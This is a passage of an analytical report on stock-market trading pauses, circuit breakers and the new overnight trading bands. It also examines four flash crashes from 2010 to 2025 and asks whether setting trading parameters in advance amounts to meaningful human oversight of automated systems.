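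*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) uses Nasdaq order-book data from the years after the 2010 flash crash, when exchanges first introduced five-minute pauses for single stocks. It compares changes in paused stocks with changes in similar episodes without a pause, which guards against blaming the pause for turbulence that would have happened anyway.

Trading pauses tended to break the price trend, led liquidity suppliers to revise their positions, and helped prices reflect information. But volatility and spreads were higher afterwards than in the comparison episodes. Traders also behaved differently before a pause because they knew one might come. A pause protects an investor whose order was about to execute at an absurd price, but it raises costs for one who wants to trade ten minutes later.

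### August 24, 2015

On the morning of August 24, 2015, trading pauses added to the market's problems. Chinese shares had fallen sharply overnight, and American stocks opened with heavy selling. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5% at its lowest, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. According to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, there were 1,278 LULD pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares.

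Some of these funds fell much further than the assets they held. One of the largest S&P 500 funds was briefly down by about 26%. Normally a market maker would prevent this by buying the fund and selling the shares it contains. If a fund trades at $47 and its holdings are worth $50 per fund share at their last prices, this trade earns $3. But suppose a third of the holdings, by value, have not opened yet or are paused. The market maker can't sell those shares and doesn't know what they are worth. If they reopen 20% lower, the fund is worth only $46.67 and the trade loses money. The fund itself might also pause, leaving the market maker with only one side of the trade done.

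A sensible market maker facing these risks bids much lower or stops bidding. Each trading pause in a large company's shares made several funds harder to price, and when a fund itself was paused, the traders who could have corrected its price had to stop.

The bands also slowed the recovery. If a fund worth $100 reopened at $70 for lack of buyers, its new upper band under the 5% rule would be $73.50. A rise toward $100 would soon hit that band and set off another pause. Some funds went through several pauses this way.

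The exchanges later changed the rules so that when a stock opens without an opening trade, its first reference price is the previous day's official close rather than a figure based on quotes in the book. After a pause, other venues must wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock, and reopening auctions can widen their price limits in steps. These changes address the bad reference prices of that morning, but market makers still cannot hedge a fund with shares whose trading is halted.

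### March 2020

Before 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading on only one day, October 27, 1997, under an older version of the rule. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, it halted trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
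| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days the index finished below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts did not end the selling. The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of the four days. A working group of exchanges and other firms reported to the SEC in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed trading without doing harm, and recommended keeping the 7%, 13% and 20% levels. The evidence that the halts calmed trading is weak, because volatility often subsides after a peak with or without a halt, and no second American stock market stayed open for comparison.

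The halts did show that the mechanism works. All exchanges stopped together and reopened in an orderly way, unlike in the scattered pauses of 2015. Stopping everything at once also avoids the hedging problem, since market makers don't have to price a fund while a third of its holdings are halted.

### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt might also cause some of the selling that the halt is meant to stop. If investors expect trading to stop when the market is down 7%, those who need to sell have a reason to hurry when it is down 6%, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

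In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market with circuit breakers and two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists. The optimists borrow to hold more shares than they could otherwise afford. They can do this safely while the market is open because they can sell a few shares at a time as the price falls.

During a trading halt, investors who borrowed to buy shares can't sell them to reduce their debt. Suppose an optimist has $100 of her own and borrows another $100 to buy $200 of shares. If bad news arrives during the halt and the shares reopen 50% lower, she has nothing left. Without debt, she would lose everything only if the shares became worthless. So she has to pay off her loan before the halt begins by selling shares to pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. As a result, the pessimists set the price at the moment of the halt,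 even if they own little of the market.

In the model, a circuit breaker narrows the daily price range because trading stops at the threshold. But before a halt, it also lowers the share price, raises volatility, and makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The pull toward the threshold grows stronger as the price approaches it. No one in the model panics or makes a mistake. The model also leaves out the problems that halts are meant to solve, such as mistyped orders and faulty programs, so it shows one drawback of halts but does not show whether their benefits are larger.

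On January 4, 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index hit both levels that same day. On January 7 it hit 5% within about 15 minutes of opening, and reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

China's two levels were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell when trading resumed had good reason to think they would have only a minute to do it. The first two American levels are six points apart, which leaves more room for prices to fall before the next halt. China's experience fits the theory well, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and two days are too few to separate the rule's effect from that of the bad news.

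Statistical tests have given more mixed results. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied stocks in Taiwan, where a share's price could move only a fixed percentage in a day. They found strong evidence that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so near the lower one. If fear of being trapped were the whole explanation, the effect should be stronger for falls.

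The working group on March 2020 found little sign that selling accelerated as the index approached 7%. However, three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening, and on March 16 the index was already past the threshold when the market opened, so there was little trading before the halts to study. Hautsch and Horvath found that traders act differently when they expect a pause, which is better evidence that anticipation matters, though it comes from single stocks. A magnet effect probably exists in some markets, and its size most likely depends on how close together the trigger levels are and how many investors have borrowed.

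### What people can do during a halt

A trading halt gives people time to find out what has gone wrong, but it may be too short. A five-minute pause would probably not have been long enough for either the Citigroup trader or Knight's staff. A 15-minute market-wide halt would have been long enough for the trader but not for Knight.

Traders can bid during a pause without fully understanding why the price fell. A fund manager who believes a company is worth $100 and sees it paused at $95 can check for news, phone a colleague and enter an order within minutes. In continuous trading, she competes with programs that respond in microseconds. In the reopening auction, an order that arrives four minutes into the pause counts the same as one that arrives in the first millisecond, provided its price is good enough. Budish and colleagues propose frequent auctions based on the same principle. Giving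 slower traders time to bid matters because they did most of the buying when many Paris stocks fell together.

An exchange can block trades below, say, $95, but it cannot make anyone buy at that price. A pause gives slower traders time to bid, but market makers can also use it to cancel their old orders and return with lower ones or not at all. A few market makers have duties when a stock reopens, notably the designated market makers on the New York Stock Exchange, but most high-frequency firms have none. If no buyer appears, the reopening auction's lower price limit keeps falling until one does.

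A halt also removes whatever liquidity was left. Someone who has to repay a lender at noon and would accept $94 can't sell to the person bidding $94. A pause in one stock doesn't stop a faulty program's orders in other stocks, and Knight's router was trading in 154 companies at once.

### Trading through the night

All of these rules were designed for the American trading day, and LULD bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In 2026 several exchanges prepared to trade for 23 hours a day, five days a week, with a break from 8 to 9 p.m. New York time. Private trading venues already matched orders overnight. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) cites an SEC staff analysis that put overnight trading at about 0.9% of US share volume, up 359% in a year. Fifteen stocks made up about half of overnight volume in August 2026, compared with 256 stocks for the same share of regular-hours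 volume, according to SEC data in Newmoney's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report on the change.

The exchanges could not simply extend the daytime bands overnight. *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* (Clancy, 2026) reported in late May that circuit breakers were among the unsettled questions. One person quoted in it argued that a band that makes sense at 10 a.m. would behave very differently at 2 a.m., when liquidity is lower and reference prices are less firm. Suppose the only trade in five minutes is a mistaken sale at $95 of a share worth $100. The daytime method would set the reference price at $95 and the bands at $90.25 and $99.75, which would exclude the correct price.

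The exchanges therefore proposed bands that stay fixed all night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), dated August 5, approved them as a temporary measure. The bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and are based on two prices, the official close and the last trade of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher.

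Suppose a share closes at $100 and falls to $92 by 7:45 p.m. Its overnight bands are $73.60 and $120, a range of $46.40, compared with $10 for a daytime Tier 1 stock at $100. For shares that close at $1 or more, the bands must also be at least $3 from each reference price. If a share closes at $5 and does not move afterwards, its bands are $2 and $8. If it closes at $2, the lower band would be below zero, so in practice the share has no floor.

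Overnight trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches a band. According to *24-Hour Trading*, the law firm Cooley's summary of Nasdaq's guidance, exchanges reject orders outside the bands and trading continues inside them. The listing exchange may halt a stock if orders keep arriving outside the bands or if the bands are interfering with price discovery. A halted stock stays closed for the rest of the night. Stocks facing a split, a merger or certain other corporate events are automatically closed overnight.

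The main objection to fixed bands is that they can preserve a stale price. If the $100 share has not moved after the close, its bands are $80 and $120. If the company then discloses a fraud at midnight that makes the share worth $60, sellers will offer shares at $80 and nobody informed will buy. An investor who thinks $80 is a bargain because it is 20% below the close overpays by $20. During the day, a pause and an auction would set a new price within minutes. Overnight, the price shown could remain at $80 until 4 a.m. unless someone at the exchange halts the stock.

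The SEC received no comments on the proposal before approving it. Six weeks later, at a roundtable on September 17, participants warned that the restrictions could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges' joint proposal, explains that the plan includes a second reference price because companies often release news after the close. This helps with news released before 7:45 p.m., but not with news at midnight. The exchanges concede that the bands may somewhat hinder price discovery, but their analysis found that the bands would materially affect only a minority of stocks, and they consider protection from absurd trades in a thin market more important. They ended the protected hours at 4 a.m. so that companies'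 morning announcements could move prices freely, which leaves no LULD bands between 4 and 9:30 a.m.

After collecting data on overnight trading, they plan to replace the fixed bands with a system closer to the daytime one, probably with moving bands. They will then have to deal with the problem of the single mistaken trade. The right choice depends on trading volume, so it may differ between the 15 busiest stocks and the thousands that hardly trade at night.

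Two other measures will affect liquidity. UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6* reports that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will not accept market orders overnight, so nobody can sell at whatever price a nearly empty book offers. According to Newmoney, the SEC also temporarily waived a rule that requires short sellers to locate shares to borrow first, at the request of a group of proprietary trading firms. The waiver makes it easier and cheaper for market makers to supply liquidity by offering shares they don't yet own, but it doesn't oblige them to do so.

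The overnight rules leave more decisions to people than the daytime rules do, when the fewest people are at work. A program can declare a limit state, but deciding whether to close a stock until morning takes human judgment. Nasdaq has advertised for staff to work from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., and other firms have also been hiring for the night. Mondaq's *Overnight Equity Trading* (2026) advises brokers to test whether their monitoring and escalation still work when the people normally responsible are asleep, and warns that alert thresholds set for the day may be meaningless in thin overnight trading.

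The target date for starting 23/5 trading was Sunday, December 6, 2026. The SEC had conditionally approved five exchanges: Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more* noted that the main New York Stock Exchange would keep its existing hours, and that some large brokers had not said by December 2 whether their customers could use the new sessions. *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026) reported on December 3 that the launch was still planned for that weekend. These reports predate the opening, so they show that the exchanges were ready to start on time but don't confirm that they did.

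## What happened in four flash crashes

In a flash crash, a price collapses and mostly recovers within minutes or hours, without news of matching size to explain it. The event tests exchange rules, trading firms' own controls and human supervisors at the same time. Four cases show who or what acted first: American stocks and futures on May 6, 2010, US Treasury bonds on October 15, 2014, the British pound on October 7, 2016, and cryptocurrencies on October 10, 2025. Two of them only partly fit the definition, since Treasury prices jumped instead of falling and the cryptocurrency crash followed major news.

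The records differ in quality. For 2010, regulators could see which account made each trade in the main futures contract. The central banks that investigated the pound had mostly anonymous data, and the figures for 2025 come largely from exchanges and data companies.

### The sale on May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, investors were worried about Greek government debt, American share prices were falling, and order books held fewer buy orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index, traded on the CME. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

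*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the American market regulators the CFTC and SEC, reports that the same company had made a similar sale within the previous year. That time its traders entered some orders by hand and used algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

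High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the fund's program was still selling. With few other buyers, the firms then began buying from and selling to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot-potato" effect.

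This trading could speed up the fund's program. Suppose firm A sells 100 contracts to firm B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A. Volume rises by 300, although nobody has taken any contracts from the fund. A program that aims for 9% of the last minute's volume would then sell 27 more.

From 2:41 the E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At its average pace since 2:32, the program would have used them up in about 24 seconds.

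### What the 16 busiest accounts did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade during stock-market hours on May 6 and the three days before it. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold all day but held little at any moment. They labelled the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500, and the two groups combined never held more than 6,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low, fast enough that it could have filled both groups' capacity in a little over two minutes. Most of the remaining contracts went to traders who could hold larger positions, probably because many of them were hedging by selling shares at the same time. Those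 share sales moved the selling pressure from futures into the stock market.

The high-frequency accounts' share of volume fell from 34.2% over the previous three days to 28.6% on May 6, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. Before and during the crash, they demanded liquidity in roughly half of their trading and supplied it in the rest.

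Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's purchases with price changes second by second. The Market Makers normally bought as the price fell, as traditional market makers tend to do. The high-frequency accounts bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, then reversed that pattern after about ten seconds. When the price collapsed, the high-frequency accounts kept trading in the same way, but the Market Makers did not.

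Such a strategy can earn money. Suppose 100 contracts are on offer at 1,100.25 and ordinary buyers take 90. A fast firm buys the last ten, the best ask rises to 1,100.50, and the firm offers its ten contracts there, near the front of the queue. If more buyers come, it makes $12.50 a contract. In a falling market, the firm sells to the last bidder at each price, so the price drops a little sooner and slower sellers get the worse price.

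High-frequency traders could therefore have made the crash worse without changing their behaviour. In a May 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash "but contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the 2017 abstract, they reported only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. The two statements are compatible, but the first is more useful to an investor who was trying to sell.

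CFTC and SEC staff relied partly on an early version of this work, so it is not fully independent of the official account. Like the Nasdaq records, its data cover only completed trades, so cancelled bids do not appear.

### The halt, the shares and the cancelled trades

At 2:45:28 p.m., a CME safeguard halted E-mini trading for five seconds. At the time, it paused trading when a chain of stop orders would have moved the price more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

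The pause probably helped, given its timing, but nobody can observe the same market without one. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, faster than before, while the price was rising. The sale could push the price down only when few buyers were waiting.

The worst price moves in many shares and exchange-traded funds came after the futures had started to recover. Market-making firms told CFTC and SEC staff that their programs had paused automatically when prices moved past preset thresholds. Traders and risk managers then had to judge whether their data were correct, how much more risk the firm could take, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms carried on, others widened their spreads, and a significant number withdrew. Some switched to manual trading but could follow only a few stocks.

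Wholesalers, which normally fill small investors' orders themselves, sent many of these orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. Some of the remaining bids were one-cent placeholders that market makers had posted because they were required to quote prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40 shortly before, briefly sold for one cent.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled them. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17 did not, because $17 was only 57.5% below $40.

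The risk of cancellation also gave market makers a reason to stay away. If a firm bought that share for $15 and sold it for $30, the exchange would cancel the purchase but not the sale. The firm would then have to buy a share at about $40 to deliver one it had sold for $30.

By 3:08 p.m. the futures were almost back to their level before the drop. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. Its lowest threshold at the time was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones average, and the Dow's low was about 9% below the previous close. Even a 10% fall could not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange also had speed bumps that slowed trading in individual stocks, and many were triggered that afternoon. The five-second futures pause is the clearest case of a control that took effect at a known moment just before the price began to recover.

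### Disputes over the cause in 2010

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators released preliminary findings on May 18 and full findings on September 30. Researchers have disputed their explanation ever since.

The CME objected first, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program ran (quoted in the finance blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). It also argued that the mood of the market was clear well before the sale began. The second point is fair, but the volume comparison is weaker because much of the volume came from firms passing contracts among themselves. It is more relevant to compare the 35,000 contracts sold before the low with the 6,000 that the fast intermediaries were willing to hold.

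The data company Nanex claimed that the fund's program never sent an order that traded on arrival. If so, the program supplied liquidity and could hardly have driven the price down directly. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

Menkveld and Yueshen mainly argue that the link between E-mini futures and SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, may have broken during the crash and recovery. Normally, when selling pushes the futures below the fund, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the fund, so buyers in both markets absorb the sale. Suppose each market has buyers for 5,000 contracts' worth within 1% of the current price. A sale of 8,000 futures contracts would move the price by less than 1% if arbitrageurs connect the markets, but by more than 1% if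 they don't. Their argument fits the evidence that arbitrageurs moved much of the selling pressure into shares if the link worked early in the crash and failed later.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for warning signs in the flow of orders. Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates the imbalance between buying and selling in each. If sellers started 7,000 of 10,000 trades in a block and buyers started 3,000, the imbalance is 4,000, or 40%. VPIN averages this over recent blocks. A high value should mean that market makers face more adverse selection. The researchers found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash.

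Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed this. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it mostly reflected trading volume. An alarm triggered by high volume would have sounded on May 6, but also on many days when no crash followed.

The last dispute is about one trader, Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. They alleged that on May 6 his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. At times these orders made up over 20% of the sell orders in the E-mini book. Other traders might have read them as a sign of heavy selling and cancelled their bids.

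Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but no court decided how much he contributed to the crash. Prosecutors said he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. His false orders could have helped reduce the number of buyers before then, but they could not have added new pressure in the last four minutes. They were worth about $200 million, a twentieth of the fund's sale.

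### US Treasury bonds, October 15, 2014

On October 15, 2014, the ten-year Treasury yield dropped sharply and then recovered within 12 minutes. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the price jumped and then fell back. *Joint Staff Report*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues on the staff of five US agencies, dates the first half of the move to 9:33–9:39 a.m. New York time. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, but no news came out at 9:33.

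The yield on the ten-year note fell by about 16 basis points in these 12 minutes, which would have raised the note's price by roughly 1.4%. The U.S. Treasury and the other agencies called a fall and recovery of this size, in so short a time and without an obvious cause, unprecedented in the market's recent history. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) gives a range of 37 basis points for the 12 minutes, but that was the range for the whole day.

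Banks and principal trading firms, the category that includes HFT firms in this market, both became more cautious after the retail figures. Liberty Street Economics reports that the quantity waiting in the order books declined while trading volume surged. For about six minutes, banks offered few or no Treasuries for sale. The principal trading firms mostly kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities.

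FIA PTG, the trading firms' industry group, quoted the official finding that its members supplied "the vast majority of market depth" and kept providing liquidity throughout the event. The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the agencies reached it themselves. Because the firms supplied most of the depth, the cuts they made to their orders had a large effect on it. A firm supplying 800 of the 1,000 contracts in a book can stay in the market all morning and still remove 600 of them by cutting its orders by three-quarters.

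Trading firms were also often on both sides of the same trade, which can happen when a firm runs several uncoordinated programs and one buys what another is selling. Treasury & Risk presents this as having made the event worse. The evidence for that is thin, but self-trading does show why record volume was a poor sign of liquidity. If a fifth of the volume in a minute comes from firms trading with themselves, that fifth gives nobody else a chance to buy or sell.

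The price recovered without a pause in trading. The accounts mention no exchange halt, and Liberty Street Economics describes trading as continuous. The official accounts don't identify anyone who stopped a program or decided to return to the market, so it is impossible to tell whether people or programs withdrew the banks' offers.

According to the legal news site JD Supra, regulators could not explain why volume stayed so high and called their findings preliminary. Unlike in 2010, they found no single large seller or buyer that played a central role.

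### The pound, October 7, 2016

The fall in sterling was the fastest of the four. It began just after midnight in London, early in the Asian trading day, when few people trade pounds. A committee of central banks traced it second by second in the BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), mainly using data from Reuters Matching (now LSEG Matching).

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
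| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins, with the pound at $1.26 |
| 00:07:11 | The pound reaches $1.2494 after £252 million of trades |
| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes a story about French demands over Brexit |
| 00:07:15 | The CME's automatic control pauses sterling futures for 10 seconds, with the pound at $1.24 |
| 00:07:29 | The futures reach their lower price limit of $1.2217 |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20, and several platforms run out of bids |
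| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491, its low on Reuters |
| 00:09:29 | The CME halts sterling futures for two minutes |
| 00:11:57 | The CME pauses sterling futures for another 10 seconds |
| About 00:20 | Prices settle about 2.2% below where they started |

Sterling fell to its Reuters low in 38 seconds, and other platforms reported even lower prices. The market worked fairly well for the first eight seconds, when spreads hardly changed and heavy selling moved the price by less than 1%. About four-fifths of the fall came after the first futures pause began. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* reports a similar pattern from a Bank of England study, which found that the later price drops were abnormal for the amount traded.

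The CME's trading pause may have made the 2016 sterling crash worse. In 2010 the CME paused trading in the futures that led share prices, and the futures price stopped falling. In 2016 its sterling futures made up only 5–10% of normal sterling trading, and the rest of the market continued. Some firms used CME prices to set their own quotes, and the BIS committee thought the interruption encouraged them to withdraw. However, prices had already moved sharply in the two seconds before the pause, and the committee could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the move.

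The futures price limit also made hedging harder. Suppose a market maker wanted to buy pounds at $1.18 on Reuters and hedge by selling futures. It could not sell futures below $1.2217, so it would need a buyer willing to pay about 4 cents more than the Reuters price. Without one, it would have to keep the risk or not bid.

Hedging by options dealers probably added to the selling. If a bank has sold a client the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24, the bank becomes more likely to have to buy those pounds as the price falls, so it sells pounds in advance as a hedge. It might need to have sold £30 million when the pound is at $1.26 and £60 million at $1.24, so it sells another £30 million as the price drops, whatever its traders think sterling is worth. Stop-loss orders also trigger sales as the price falls. The *Financial Times* story contained nothing new and came ten seconds after the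 fall began, so it could have added to the selling but did not start it.

In *Market Functioning* (2017), Chris Salmon, then head of markets at the Bank of England, attributed part of the fall to withdrawals by "both human and automated traders". The anonymous data do not show how much of the withdrawal was by HFT firms. Separate data from British supervisors indicate that some participants' share of trading rose significantly as others left, so a single trader could have had a large effect on the price.

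People's decisions before the crash may have mattered more than anything they did in those 38 seconds. The committee thought staff working at that hour had less experience with sterling, lower risk limits, and less knowledge of which algorithms suited a thin market. BusinessLIVE's *Report on sterling flash crash is out* (2017) adds that regulators had reportedly been looking at a trader at Citi in Japan. Citi maintained that its trading operations had worked properly. The committee did not examine individual conduct, and it could not rule out a typing error or market abuse, although it found little or no hard data to support either.

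Afterwards, some parties agreed to cancel trades or change their prices. Currency trading has no exchange that can set one rule for everyone. Some derivatives contracts required an official low, but banks were reluctant to agree on one among themselves because they feared breaking competition law.

### Cryptocurrencies, October 10, 2025

At about 4:50 p.m. New York time on Friday, October 10, 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 earlier in the day, fell to around $105,000 within roughly half an hour and recovered part of the loss over the next few hours. Many smaller coins lost more than half their value for a few minutes. The tariff news explains the initial fall, but not why some coins briefly traded close to zero.

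Much of the selling came from the exchanges' own risk controls. Many cryptocurrency traders borrow heavily to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. A trader with $10,000 of collateral might hold a $100,000 position. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down, which can cause the exchange to sell other traders' positions too. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way within a day, in over 1.6 million accounts. Exchanges report these closures differently, so the total is approximate.

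Hyperliquid, a large exchange for perpetual futures, used auto-deleveraging that evening. An exchange may do this when it cannot sell a failed position at a good enough price and its reserve fund cannot cover the loss. It closes the profitable positions of traders on the other side, which protects the exchange but can remove a market maker's hedge. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of bitcoin on one exchange and has sold $1 million of perpetual futures on another. If bitcoin falls 10%, the firm's gains and losses cancel. If the second exchange then closes the futures position and bitcoin drops another 5%, the firm loses $45,000 on the bitcoin it still owns. A firm that expects this has good reason to stop bidding.

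The timing also left traders fewer ways to hedge. Trading in American funds that hold bitcoin had ended at 4 p.m., and the CME's bitcoin futures closed for the weekend at 5 p.m., ten minutes after the announcement. Cryptocurrency exchanges stayed open and had no equivalent of the American market-wide halt.

On Binance, the largest exchange, the token USDe, which is meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral using prices from its own order book, so some customers who had pledged the token lost their positions because of a price found only there. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed its method. It said the token fell after the wider market had hit its low, which would mean the token's fall did not cause the crash. Critics thought Binance's system had made the losses worse, but Binance's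 timeline doesn't show by how much.

Order book depth fell sharply at the worst moment. This suggests that automated market makers withdrew, but the public data mostly do not show which firms left or whether a person or a program made that decision.

### Who or what acted first

In the table, "documented" means official investigators or trading records support the answer. "Reported" means it rests on accounts from exchanges, data companies or the press, and "inferred" means it follows from timing or interviews.

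| | US stocks and futures, 2010 | Treasuries, 2014 | Pound, 2016 | Cryptocurrencies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the main move lasted | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the futures low, the steepest part 4.5 minutes (documented) | 6 minutes, then 6 minutes back (documented) | 38 seconds to the Reuters low (documented) | About 30 minutes from the announcement (reported) |
| What HFT firms did | Bought, then sold about 2,000 futures and traded heavily with one another (documented); some paused or left in shares (from interviews) | Kept quoting as a group, in smaller amounts (documented) | Some automated traders withdrew (documented); the HFT share is unknown | Probably withdrew (inferred) |
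| First automatic control | Five-second futures pause at 2:45:28 p.m. (documented); some firms' own pauses and stock speed bumps may have come earlier | No exchange halt (inferred from continuous trading) | Ten-second futures pause, 12 seconds after the fall began (documented) | Forced closure of positions, which added to the selling (reported) |
| First known human action | Staff decided whether to restart paused programs, at about 2:45 p.m. or soon after (from interviews) | None identified | None identified during the fall | Traders could add collateral; exchange staff arranged compensation later (reported) |
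| Whether it mattered | Withdrawals probably deepened the falls in single shares (inferred) | Unknown | Choices of staff, limits and algorithms beforehand may have deepened the fall (inferred) | Compensation reduced some customers' losses but came too late to affect prices (reported) |
| Never settled | How much weight to give the sale, the broken link between markets and spoofing | Why volume stayed so high | Whether the futures pause made the fall worse, and whether one trader did | How much Binance's pricing of collateral added |

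The findings about HFT firms are not fully comparable because Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts by how they traded, while the agencies that studied Treasuries classified them by type of company. The agencies therefore grouped a bank's fastest trading desk with the banks. If that desk stopped quoting on October 15, 2014, its withdrawal would count as evidence that banks left and trading firms stayed.

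## Whether setting parameters in advance is meaningful oversight

Investigators and reporters have not identified anyone who stopped one of the four flash crashes by hand. But people had chosen the programs, the limits and the exchange rules beforehand. Whether that counts as oversight depends on whether oversight requires a person to approve each action, to be able to step in while the system runs, or to set limits and answer for the results.

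High-frequency trading is too fast for people to approve each action. A program at the EU's minimum rate for high-frequency trading sends 61,200 messages in an eight-and-a-half-hour day. At three seconds per message, checking them all would take 51 hours, or six people working without a break to supervise one program in one stock. Every quote would reach the exchange at least three seconds late, and faster traders would profit from the outdated prices. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that people tend to accept what an automated system proposes, so the six would probably approve everything. The Citigroup trader in 2022 had only one basket to approve and still clicked past 711 warnings.

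The test of information, understanding and time applies to a person who can step in. Someone who only sets limits in advance may not be watching when they take effect, so calling this oversight requires a different justification.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had worked out what it involved. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it, adapted from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it would have responded to good reasons for acting otherwise and they accept that process as their own.

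The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and would still respond correctly if the circumstances changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were right, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

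The mutual fund's program on May 6, 2010, had a similar flaw. It sold in proportion to trading volume, presumably because high volume usually means that many people want to buy. But volume also included the contracts that fast firms were passing among themselves, so the program kept selling when other buyers were scarce.

Whether a system tracks human reasons also depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include designers and lawmakers as well as operators, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad aims. A market-making program that almost stops buying when volatility doubles follows its owners' reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a self-driving car must obey the traffic rules that public authorities set, whatever its driver prefers. EU law requires trading firms not to contribute to disorderly markets, so by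 the same reasoning the program should respond to that aim. People who disagree about how much a firm owes the market will therefore disagree about whether its program is under meaningful human control.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving.

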